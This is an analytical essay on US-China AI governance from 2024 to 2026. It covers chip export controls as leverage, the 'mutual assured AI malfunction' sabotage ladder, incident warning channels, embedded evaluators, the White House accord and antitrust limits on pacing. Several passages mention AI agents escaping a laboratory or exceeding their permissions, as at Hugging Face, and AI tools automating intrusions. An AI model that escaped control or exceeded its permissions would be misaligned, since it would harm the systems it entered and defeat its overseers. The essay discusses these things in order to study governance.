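In 2025 China made a threat of its own, to cut off supplies of rare earths, the metals that go into missiles, drones and many other high-tech products, and Trump lowered his tariffs and sought a truce. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) attributes the change in chip policy to fear of trade disruption. By September 2026 the administration had still held back from harsher measures against chip smuggling and from sanctions on Chinese companies accused of distillation, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. In that article, Kyle Chan pointed out that American data centres also rely on Chinese components. In Fearon's terms, each government would be making the lack of a deal worse for the other, and it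 isn't obvious which would give in first.

Congress is the reason to doubt that Washington would stop. American politics had become more hostile to chip sales by November 2026, which makes the threat more believable. According to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*, officials designed the rule on rented computing power to calm public anger over Nvidia's sales to firms suspected of passing chips on to China, but also to avoid antagonising Beijing too much. GZERO expected Congress to add further export controls to the annual defence bill. If these become law, a president cannot easily lift them in exchange for pacing. China would then face the penalty whether or not it agreed, and would have little reason to agree.

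Many who favour strong chip export controls, including Amodei, want to tighten them to preserve the American lead. In May 2026 the Carnegie Endowment published an argument that Washington should reject any "chips for safety" deal, as it did in 2024. Such a deal would ease controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. Yet looser controls were what Beijing most clearly wanted from the September summit, according to Tech Trenches' *Why the US Wants an AI Deal With China*, a blog post that draws on Reuters and Nikkei reports. The United States can use chips to stay ahead or offer them in exchange for a deal on the pace of AI development, but each chip it sells under such a deal shortens its lead.

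Throttling could also use up the leverage it depends on. McFaul, in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, warns against complete decoupling because a China that no longer needed the American economy would have less to lose from invading Taiwan. By the same reasoning, a China with enough chips of its own would have less to lose from refusing a deal on pacing. Anthropic thinks that day is far off, citing an estimate that Huawei would produce only 4 per cent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. On those figures, the threat would remain effective for some years, probably long enough for one serious negotiation.

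### Threatening sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think rivals will restrain each other even without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of Scale AI, which supplies training data. They fear that a state with a vastly more powerful AI could dominate all others, or could lose control of it and endanger everyone. They expect that rivals would find either outcome intolerable and would disable such a project before it succeeded. Because each state knows this, it should be deterred from trying. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

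They describe a ladder of increasingly severe measures:

1. Spies read a developer's messages and learn about its projects.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly corrupt a training run or steal the model.
3. Hackers openly attack data centres, their cooling or their power supply.
4. Armed forces strike data centres or power plants.
5. The state threatens targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and his co-authors think defence against all this is impractical. No one can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Burying one would take three to five times as long as building it normally, push the cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and still leave it vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

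They also argue against relying on a large lead, because superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". They predict that an American crash programme to build superintelligence would provoke China to attack the programme or escalate in other ways. They are equally doubtful about a voluntary halt, because armies want the capabilities that would trigger it. Wang's position seems less settled. Weeks before the strategy appeared, he ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

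States have sabotaged each other's weapons programmes. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear work and cyber operations against the Iranian and North Korean programmes. But in these cases the saboteur was already at war with its target or was much more powerful. None involved two nuclear-armed equals, and none shows a state abandoning a project because it feared sabotage. According to the same paper, a balance based on sabotage would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's projects and had the means to disrupt them.

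The measures least likely to start a war are also poor deterrents. Hendrycks and his colleagues recommend subtle cyberattacks partly because training runs are unpredictable, so engineers may take the damage for an ordinary failure. But a state that doesn't know it has been attacked has no reason to change its behaviour. Engineers might also mistake a bug, or an agent that escaped from a foreign laboratory by accident, for a rival's attack.

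*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also objects that deterrence could become unstable. Developers may improve their security until hackers can no longer damage a training run. Deterrence would then rest on the threat of missiles alone, and small disputes about AI could become military crises.

Hendrycks and his colleagues anticipated much of this. They recommend that governments explain their escalation ladders to each other, build large data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. They also hope the danger of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections, so that rivals can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service. For the longer run, they suggest jointly controlled off-switches.

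These are sensible precautions, but almost all of them require negotiation. Hendrycks and his co-authors say deterrence can arise "without lengthy treaty negotiations", which may be true of the initial fear. Keeping deterrence from ending in war would take regular talks between the same governments and agreement on which projects are dangerous, so sabotage looks more like a danger that could push rivals to negotiate than a substitute for talking.

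### What the view predicts about the talks of 2024 to 2026

Fearon's theory predicts fairly clearly that when governments do not expect to be able to monitor an agreement, they will discuss how to make monitoring possible, sign vague agreements for political purposes, or not bargain at all. Supporters of the security view should therefore expect the American and Chinese governments to have agreed only on things that required them to give up little. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* applies the same reasoning to the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, calling it a sensible step but no template for agreements that would constrain China's AI development.

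This prediction has held so far, since none of the agreements limits what developers may build. A binding limit with no way to detect or punish violations would have been evidence against the theory. But people who put standards first would also have predicted vague agreements, because the two sides lack common tests, so the vagueness alone doesn't show which view is right.

The timing of the talks is a better test. If American pressure produces cooperation, China should have cooperated more when Washington tightened its controls than when it relaxed them. Instead, official talks resumed in May 2026, after Washington had reopened chip sales. The tighter rule of November came three days before the Shenzhen meeting, too late to explain much of what happened there, and China threatened countermeasures in response. This counts against the simplest form of the argument for a protected lead, though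 not decisively, since Washington never offered to lift a control in return for a safety commitment, the kind of exchange that Salib and Goldstein propose.

China has also taken some steps on safety without an enforceable agreement. The Carnegie Endowment, in its argument against trading chips, notes that Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested models for extreme risks and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark found its results similar to his company's. Supporters of the security view can answer that testing a model is much easier than agreeing not to build one.

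The view also predicts that the follower will resist limits, but in September 2026 the United States, the leader, also refused them when Trump rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown. American pressure on China could not have produced a pacing deal that the American president did not want.

New export controls from Congress would be a clearer test of whether pressure works. If it does, Beijing should offer firmer terms on AI safety to get the controls lifted. If the critics are right, Beijing will suspend the AI dialogue or restrict rare earths again.

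## The case for talking to rivals without waiting for either

In *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain* (2026), Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment argues that rivals can start talking now, without a common standard or a position of strength. He rejects the views of two camps in Washington. One wants full treaties, although the United States and China can't yet agree on which AI risks are the most serious. The other expects progress only if China is desperate. Julian Gewirtz and Matt Sheehan similarly argue in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* (2026) that neither country is ready to slow down, but that they "still have plenty to talk about".

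Supporters say that contact lowers the danger immediately, and that it gradually produces the shared vocabulary and knowledge of the other side that people who hold the other two views want before talks begin. The first claim has better evidence than the second.

### Dangers that cross a coalition's border

In the Toda Peace Institute's reply to Amodei's June 2026 essay, Jordan Ryan argues against excluding rivals. He accepts Amodei's list of dangers but objects to the remedy, a coalition of democracies. A pathogen designed with an AI model's help would infect people whatever alliances their governments had joined. Inspections have to happen where the risk is, and a coalition whose members inspect only one another would learn nothing about the laboratories that worry them most. Ryan adds that states are more likely to obey rules they helped to write, and that many developing countries are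 among the most exposed because their cyber defences are weak and their hospitals cannot absorb a surge of patients. He wants to follow the example of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which included rivals from the start.

Ryan's point about inspection is his strongest, but taking part in talks does not by itself give a state access to a rival's laboratories. He himself notes that negotiators spent a decade on a system of checks for the Biological Weapons Convention, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001 and left the negotiations. He concludes that governments should begin early because such work is slow. The same history could equally suggest that ten years of talks produce no inspections if a powerful state decides it doesn't want them.

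The argument for starting early is more convincing for steps that require little of either country. A regular meeting takes officials' time and a warning line needs a few staff, but neither country has to give up chips or models. R. David Edelman, who has taken part in an unofficial US-China dialogue on AI and national security for seven years, argued in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) for keeping such talks going through periods of rivalry.

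### An accident that looks like an attack

In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche asked how one government would assure the other that an AI agent inside the other's infrastructure had got there by accident. That has since become harder. In early December, American officials said they suspected China-linked hackers of using an AI tool called Artex to break into several US agencies, including networks used by the CIA and FBI. China denied the accusation. The tool automates attacks and can hit many organisations in quick succession, according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*. If an agent escaped from a Chinese laboratory now, American officials would probably take it for another attack.

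An invented example shows how much a warning could help. Suppose American officials believe that nine in ten automated intrusions from China are deliberate. Suppose also that Beijing would send a warning after 80 per cent of accidents, but would falsely claim an accident after 20 per cent of attacks. A warning would then raise the chance that an intrusion was an accident from 10 per cent to about 31 per cent. If the officials had initially thought accident and attack equally likely, the same warning would raise it to 80 per cent. Warnings therefore reassure officials least when suspicion is already high, which is when governments most need them.

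Contact beforehand can improve these odds. Officials who have met may start with a less extreme guess, and each exposed false warning makes the next one less useful to the liar. Engineers on each side can also exchange details that are hard to fake, such as the accounts an agent used. None of this would be enough for a channel first opened during a crisis.

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay from mid-2025, applies the same worry to the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people at most intellectual work. The most important factor may be whether Beijing or Washington believes the other is about to build AGI first. That belief might lead either government to attack data centres, or lead Beijing to move against Taiwan, where American companies have their most advanced chips made. The essay treats misunderstanding as the main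 risk wherever there is no dialogue.

Talks can correct a mistake of this kind if the mistaken government believes what it hears. But a country on the verge of a breakthrough would have a strong reason to deny it, and its rival would know that. So talks are better at clearing up confusion over a product launch or a research paper than at settling whether a secret project exists.

### Rival institutions

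Another argument for including rivals is that those left out build institutions of their own. China launched its World AI Cooperation Organization in 2026, a year after proposing it, and it already has 37 member states. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, gave it early support. China promises in its draft export rules for new AI models to help members build up their own AI. Daniel Remler, who coordinated AI policy in the office of the State Department's technology envoy until 2025, described these steps in a Foreign Affairs essay summarised by the news site Arab 48.

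Remler is a sceptic, but these facts fit Ryan's prediction that poorer countries will not rally to rules written without them. They are weaker evidence that exclusion drove China to build the organisation, since Britain had invited China to Bletchley and China had a place in every UN process on AI. Remler's account suggests that chips mattered more. When Xi launched the organisation, he criticised governments that stretch the idea of national security too far and called for "openness", which Remler interprets partly as access to American chips. Admitting China to the network of AI safety institutes would not have resolved that complaint.

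### Chinese advocates, from the state press to the universities

Many Chinese writers also want talks, though they speak with different degrees of official backing. Global Times, a state newspaper, is the closest to the government. In October 2026 a commentator there used the July break-in at Hugging Face to argue that such risks exist whichever country's company built the model (Global Times' *US should not view AI devt through lens of ‘hegemonic preservation’*). The commentator proposed that the United States and China begin with arrangements for reporting incidents and testing whether agents exceed their permissions, and that both accept reciprocal constraints. But the commentator warned that Washington could use arms control language to write the existing technological gap into international rules.

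Writers at Tsinghua CISS, the security centre that holds unofficial talks with Brookings, put less weight on the American lead. They argue that AI safety belongs on the agenda whenever the leaders meet, because instability from AI in one country can quickly spread to others. The centre is part of a state university and must stay within what the government tolerates, but it does not set policy. The Chinese scientists who joined Western colleagues in calling for joint red lines, including Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of the same university, are further from policymaking, and their proposals do not commit the government to anything.

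Chinese officials mean different things by AI safety. Samm Sacks of New America, an American think tank, gives two examples from September 2026 in a column in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, described AI as an instrument of "cognitive warfare" that threatens China's political system. A report linked to the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, covered attacks on power, transport and health care and a catastrophic loss of control over superintelligent AI, and called for tests before release. An American delegation would need to know which of these concerns its counterparts had come to discuss.

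The Future of Life Institute (2024) argued that keeping China in the talks strengthens the people in Beijing who worry about safety, and it wanted China at the first meeting of the safety institutes. China was not included, but the regulator's report appeared anyway, so Chinese concern about loss of control evidently did not depend on membership. Contact may still have helped, since scientists from both countries went on meeting.

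### A joint laboratory

*DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes a shared American and Chinese AI company. The proposal followed DeepSeek's release of R1, a model that matched some of the best American ones. The paper compares the contest between the two countries to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner with a head start of nine and a half miles should run, but two runners who start together should agree to cancel the race.

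If winning the race would bring a gain of G, losing would bring a loss of L, and cancelling would leave things as they are, then racing is better than cancelling only when the chance of winning is greater than L / (G + L). A government that thinks being dominated would be nine times as bad as dominating would be good needs more than a 90 per cent chance of winning, so in an even race it should want to cancel.

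Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that AI may not work like a footrace, since each further step ahead could be worth more than the last. They answer that this gives a clear leader reason to race harder, but gives two nearly level countries little reason to do so, because the first steps ahead are worth the least and the rival can match them.

American and Chinese chief executives would run the laboratory together, and the two governments would share control and the tax revenue from its profits equally. Both countries would receive the strongest systems at the same time, so neither would be tempted to strike before the other caught up. The plan works only if the joint laboratory stays ahead of all others, because otherwise each country would suspect the other of racing in secret. Goldstein and Salib expect the best models to need large, conspicuous facilities, so the two governments would have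 to monitor only the most advanced developers. They cite the New START nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia as a precedent, but admit that its checks broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine.

A joint laboratory would require far more than contact, including a common rule for releasing models, a way to check that no better laboratory existed elsewhere, and chips that Washington does not allow China to buy. Successful talks could lead to such a laboratory, but they could hardly begin with one. Goldstein and Salib have since proposed instead that Washington threaten to throttle China's AI industry to get a deal on pacing.

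### How participants judged Geneva

The Geneva meeting of May 2024 came closest to a test of talking without preconditions, and most accounts of the day itself are unflattering. American officials had said beforehand that Washington's policies were not up for negotiation, according to TechCentral's *US, China to discuss AI risks amid nuclear war fears* (2024). *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) recounts that the Chinese delegates treated the American worry about runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned to export controls. The Carnegie Endowment thinks the two sides had come to discuss different things. The Americans had brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese had sent foreign policy specialists who wanted the chip controls lifted.

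Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". But he called the Lima statement on nuclear weapons that followed "a breaking of the seal" and said he had urged the incoming Trump team to take up the dialogue. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), he admitted that the statement might sound like an easy win, but described it as the first substantive one the two countries' leaders had made together on AI and national security.

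Some Chinese observers also link the two events. The newsletter post *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the 2024 dialogue with producing a later agreement. The order of events fits, but Washington had been pressing China to keep humans in charge of nuclear decisions before the Geneva meeting. That meeting may have helped prepare the statement, though Biden and Xi might have agreed to it without the meeting.

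### Stalling and trade concessions

Remler thinks it is a fantasy to separate cooperation on AI safety from competition. He argues that Beijing has long used safety talks to present American export controls as the main obstacle to cooperation, while many in Washington imagined that the talks were separate from the rivalry. The country that is behind in AI also has good reason to prolong a dialogue indefinitely if the leader holds back new restrictions, or slows its companies, for as long as the talks last.

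The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, gives a historical reason for distrust, which is that American leaders after the Cold War wrongly expected economic openness to make China politically liberal. That is a fair warning against expecting talks to change China's aims, but an incident channel requires much less, because it can work between governments that still dislike each other.

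So far there is no clear evidence that talks have delayed the United States. In mid-October 2026, a few weeks after the September summit, the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's technology from their systems, and the wider chip rule followed in November. No American company has slowed down because of the dialogue. China did regain access to some advanced chips in 2025, but official AI talks were suspended at the time.

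The charge that China wants trade concessions is better supported. Thorbecke (2026) argues in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that the talks must stay separate from the economic contest, yet Bessent and He Lifeng run both. Some supporters of dialogue would mix the two on purpose. The Cairo Review's essay suggests relaxing controls on the chips that run finished models as a confidence-building measure, which is a clear example of what critics of "chips for safety" deals fear.

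Beijing has the opposite suspicion. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China, according to Thorbecke. An agenda limited to incidents and testing would give both governments less to suspect.

### The wrong people in the room

Sending engineers would fix only part of what went wrong in Geneva. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* ("How the two superpowers will tame artificial intelligence"), an analysis published in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, examines what the governments' own testers can do. Many of China's best technical experts work at research institutes that cannot demand access to a company's most advanced models or internal logs. Authority over the companies is divided among the internet regulator, the industry ministry and several other agencies. The main American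 testing centre has a budget of about $15 million a year, against nearly $90 million for its British counterpart, and no federal law requires developers to report safety incidents to the government.

On this evidence, the sceptics are right that delegates can promise very little about what companies will do. But waiting would not give delegates more authority, and a promise to warn the other country at least gives each government a reason to find out what its own companies are doing. Both governments have begun to do so, though probably more because of the summer's incidents than the dialogue. A White House task force is working out how companies should report breaches, and Chinese officials have visited laboratories to discuss limits on releasing the most advanced models.

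### A meeting in place of action

A summit gives leaders something to announce, which may reduce the pressure on them to pass laws. This criticism is the hardest to test because nobody can know what Washington and Beijing would have done without the meetings. But if the governments still describe the incident channel as a plan after another year of summits, the sceptics will have the stronger case.

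Singer, who favours talks, also warns that discussing only what the two sides can agree on today could leave them with rules the technology has outgrown. The agenda needs regular additions, and the agents that got into Hugging Face show how quickly a new item can become urgent.

### What contact can do without standards

Rivals who are in contact can warn each other about incidents. This needs a little common ground, since each side must recognise what the other calls an incident, but officials can start with a few plain examples and add more as cases arise. They do not need a tested method for measuring dangerous capabilities.

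Talks can also show that a belief about the other side is wrong, or at least disputed. *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* (Kulacki, 2025) describes an unofficial dialogue in Tokyo in December 2025, where an AI expert from a leading Chinese university gave an account very different from the American story of a desperate race to superintelligence. One professor cannot speak for China's government, but American officials could raise his account with their Chinese counterparts and see how they respond.

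Rivals can also compare their fears. Thorbecke's measure of success is that each side learns enough about the other's fears, and how it manages them, that suspicion is no longer an excuse for reckless speed. Chinese scientists, Western developers and staff of several safety institutes did something like this in Singapore in May 2025, when they drew up a common list of research priorities. According to The Cairo Review's essay, no leading Chinese AI company attended, so the list was drawn up without some of the companies whose models it covered.

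Talks alone cannot secure limits on development. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. Even if they are right, Washington could learn from talks only that Beijing also sees restraint as rational, not whether a Chinese laboratory had stopped training a model.

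## Whether companies have reason to keep a shared standard

Even if mutual restraint is the rational choice for the United States and China, the companies that would have to practise it may prefer to race. The standards-first approach depends on developers keeping common rules while they compete for customers, researchers and investors. If a company drops the rules as soon as a competitor gets ahead, American negotiators will have little evidence of restraint to show Beijing.

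### When careful development pays

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, explained in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) how companies could end up racing even if none of them wanted to. In older industries, such as pharmaceuticals, regulators, courts and customers make an unsafe product expensive for its maker. The three expected these pressures to be weaker for AI, because buyers can hardly judge whether a complex model is safe and because an accident could harm people who never bought it. If one company cuts its safety work to move faster, its competitors have reason to do the same. The companies then end up in roughly the same order as before, with riskier products.

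Five factors make it likelier that the companies will be careful together:

1. High trust: each company is confident that the others will be careful too.
2. Shared upside: everyone gains a lot if all are careful.
3. Low exposure: a company loses little if it is careful and its competitors are not.
4. Low advantage: a company gains little by rushing while the others are careful.
5. Shared downside: everyone loses a lot if all of them rush.

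Askell and colleagues model the choice as a game between two companies. A company should be careful if

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

Here p is the chance that the other company is careful. The company's own payoff is a if both are careful, b if only it is careful, c if only it rushes, and d if both rush.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company earns 10 if both companies are careful, 0 if only it is careful, 12 if only it rushes and 4 if both rush. Rushing then earns more whatever the other company does, and when cheating is this lucrative, trust alone does not make being careful the better choice. Now suppose a regulator imposes a fine of 3 on any company that rushes. Rushing alone then earns 9 and rushing together earns 1, so being careful earns more on average if the competitor is more likely than not to be careful. With a fine above 4, being careful always earns more,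 so trust is no longer needed. As with states, the prospect of retaliation gives companies a further reason to be careful, but Askell and colleagues warned that this reason weakens if AI advances so fast that the race is in effect a single round.

Trust between today's developers is low. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* pointed out that when Anthropic called for a verifiable pause in June 2026, laboratories had no way to confirm that others had stopped, no agreed threshold for what counted as going too fast, and no body with the authority to call a pause.

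The leading developers are so close together that each could lose a lot by waiting while others rush, and gain a lot by rushing while others wait. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), a partisan but detailed account of Amodei's second pacing essay, reports that he called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a new model also speeds up work on the next one, a company that rushes gains more than a few weeks of sales. Chinese developers would lose less than Anthropic by letting somebody else go first, since a follower can copy the leader's methods and learn from its mistakes, but they would gain a great deal by rushing while the Americans waited.

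The companies do share a fear of accidents. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, thinks this fear is enough to keep them careful, because consumers will not buy a dangerous product and a developer that fails to correct its models will fall behind (summarised in Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*). His argument works fairly well for a chatbot that gives bad advice, since customers notice, but badly for a model that a company uses only inside its own laboratory to build the next one, because it has no customers.

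In the second part of his essay, Amodei describes another incentive, the "Race to the Top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. This is one chief executive's account of his own recruiting, but it fits what happened in September, when Altman promised to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators as soon as Amodei proposed them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give competitors a false idea of how much recruits care about it.

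### What the companies promised and what they did

Anthropic's own policy shows how exposure to competitors weakens a promise. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy had promised a pause in development if safeguards were inadequate. Under the version rewritten in February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Amodei applies the same reasoning to countries when he makes any American slowdown depend on the lead over China.

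The promise to embed evaluators has been carried out more fully than most. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six employees of METR had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessors. Under the terms described in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can demand narrow redactions, and METR may object to a redaction in public without revealing the redacted material. The terms also put customer data, legally privileged documents and the architecture of the models off limits. Anthropic withholds the architecture partly because evaluators may also work for its competitors, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

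Other evaluators get less access than METR. Anthropic has three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, need the company's approval to publish. OpenAI had promised evaluators but did not yet have them in mid-October, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Reuters reported the same week that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. After Amodei's second essay appeared, Mowshowitz wrote that the commitment "has not entirely survived contact with reality", because companies with trade secrets find full access expensive and annoying. Even METR's access may not be enough to cover the company. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level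 access to assess AI risks*, comparing them with the large teams of examiners inside big banks.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September, reaches more companies but asks less of them. Each company promises four layers of control:

- technical controls on its models, including controls that keep them from hacking into systems
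- an internal team that checks the controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of the board that receives the reports

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the government does not appoint the auditor and that the companies have not yet agreed on a testing method, though they promised to meet regularly to set standards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." But the signers conceded that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry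 Leaders*.

Two older schemes suggest that the lack of a regulator matters. Industries often try to police themselves after an accident or a scandal. American nuclear operators have the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice, and the chemical industry has a programme called Responsible Care. Askell and colleagues report that the nuclear scheme is generally considered more successful, and suggest that the reason may be its agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can monitor the scheme and impose serious penalties. The accord is more like the chemical programme, since nobody can punish a company that ignores it.

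Amodei asked for the missing penalties in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on 30 November. His proposed law has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier in general. The speed limit is the most specific. According to *Anthropic* (2026), a report in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it to improve the capabilities of later models, and regulators could extend the wait. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a reactor. It would give people time to study a model before using it to build its successor.

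Anthropic has adopted a shorter version on its own, which bars new frontier models from capabilities research for 14 days but exempts safety work. It has postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. It is also holding back the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at spotting misuse. Anthropic took these steps shortly after releasing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which the Bulgarian news site Actualno reports came out earlier in November.

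| Commitment | What binds the company | Who checks | Carried out by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scaling policy, as rewritten in February | Its own policy, which it can rewrite | Anthropic, and since October METR | In June Anthropic said it had substantially carried out its framework |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | A voluntary pledge and its terms with METR | METR reports in public, subject to redactions | Yes for METR, with six staff; other evaluators have less access |
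| OpenAI's embedded evaluators | A voluntary pledge | Evaluators whom OpenAI chooses | Still a promise in mid-October |
| White House accord, six companies | Nothing enforceable | An outside auditor whom each company chooses | Anthropic has evaluators at work; the accord sets no common test |
| Anthropic's steps in Part 2 | Its own announcement | Anthropic, with METR free to comment | The 14-day bar and the training delay are in force |

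The 14 days are less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants Congress to impose. That is roughly what the game predicts, since a company will make a small sacrifice for restraint by itself but will make a larger one only if its competitors must too. Google meanwhile released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. This broke no promise, because the accord Google signed does not mention speed.

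A law would not prevent all cheating. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could write requirements for a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game. He points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's law on frontier AI and kept its scaling policy alongside it.

### Why competitors may not simply agree to slow down

An agreement between competitors to slow down could be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If a court decides that an agreement only restricts output, it rules the agreement illegal "per se", without considering any benefits. Otherwise, it applies the "rule of reason" and weighs the benefits against the harm to competition.

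The law firm Holland & Knight explains in *AI Pacing Agreements* why pacing could fall into the first category. Companies that agree to improve their products more slowly are limiting their output, and a good motive is unlikely to make a bare limit on output legal. A court would treat companies quite differently if they did safety research together but each set its own timetable. Existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection.

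Six days after Amodei's September essay, four consumers filed the first lawsuit, suing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in a federal court in California. They claim that the slowdown could harm paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs have no leaked emails and do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. They treat the essay as an offer and Altman's public agreement as its acceptance. They also cite Amodei's statement that some conversations would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman's later statement that OpenAI would not wait for one, as proof that the companies knew the risk. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in June OpenAI was still arguing that decisions about pace "should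 not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group".

Several chief executives praising the same essay may not amount to an agreement, and antitrust specialists disagree about how a court would judge an actual agreement. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe ultimately increase output and promote competition. John Bergmayer of the consumer group Public Knowledge thinks the companies created a legal problem for themselves by talking about a slowdown, when they could have talked about developing safety protocols together and presented later releases as only a consequence.

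A shared safety standard could also do harm if companies agreed not to exceed it. In a European case, several carmakers worked together on cleaning up exhaust fumes and then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about a billion dollars, according to Clubic. A similar agreement on AI safety would stop the competition in responsible practices that Amodei hopes for.

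The American government could remove the obstacle in three ways, which differ in how much they would protect and how much opposition they face.

Congress could pass a speed limit of the kind Amodei proposes, and companies that obeyed it would not need an agreement with each other. Democrats, who take control of both houses in January 2027, have called for legislation, but the White House may not welcome it, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

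Congress could instead grant a narrow exemption for safety talks. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects the reactions of current and former officials, who are mostly sceptical. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under Biden, thinks legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law does not forbid it.

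The easiest option is for the government to issue guidance. In 2014 the two antitrust agencies said companies could share technical information about cyber threats without much legal risk. The Justice Department is reportedly considering new guidance for AI, and a company can already ask it to review a specific plan. But the 2014 statement covers technical data, not the pace of development or the timing of releases. An agency's assurance also wouldn't stop consumers from suing, as four already have.

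Antitrust law therefore permits some of the proposals made by people who put standards first and obstructs others. Companies can probably share testing methods now, and any company may slow down alone, though that leaves it most exposed to competitors. They can hardly set a common limit on the speed of development without a government's help. An American company and a Chinese one that agreed on such a limit would probably face the same problem in American courts, so a limit covering both countries would have to come from the two governments.

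### What Chinese developers would gain or lose

Chinese companies compete under different conditions, some of which would make a shared standard easier to keep. The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, which favours slowing down, estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China. The six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. A company with few chips cannot easily exploit a competitor's pause. But safety testing also sets it back more, because every chip used for a test is unavailable for training.

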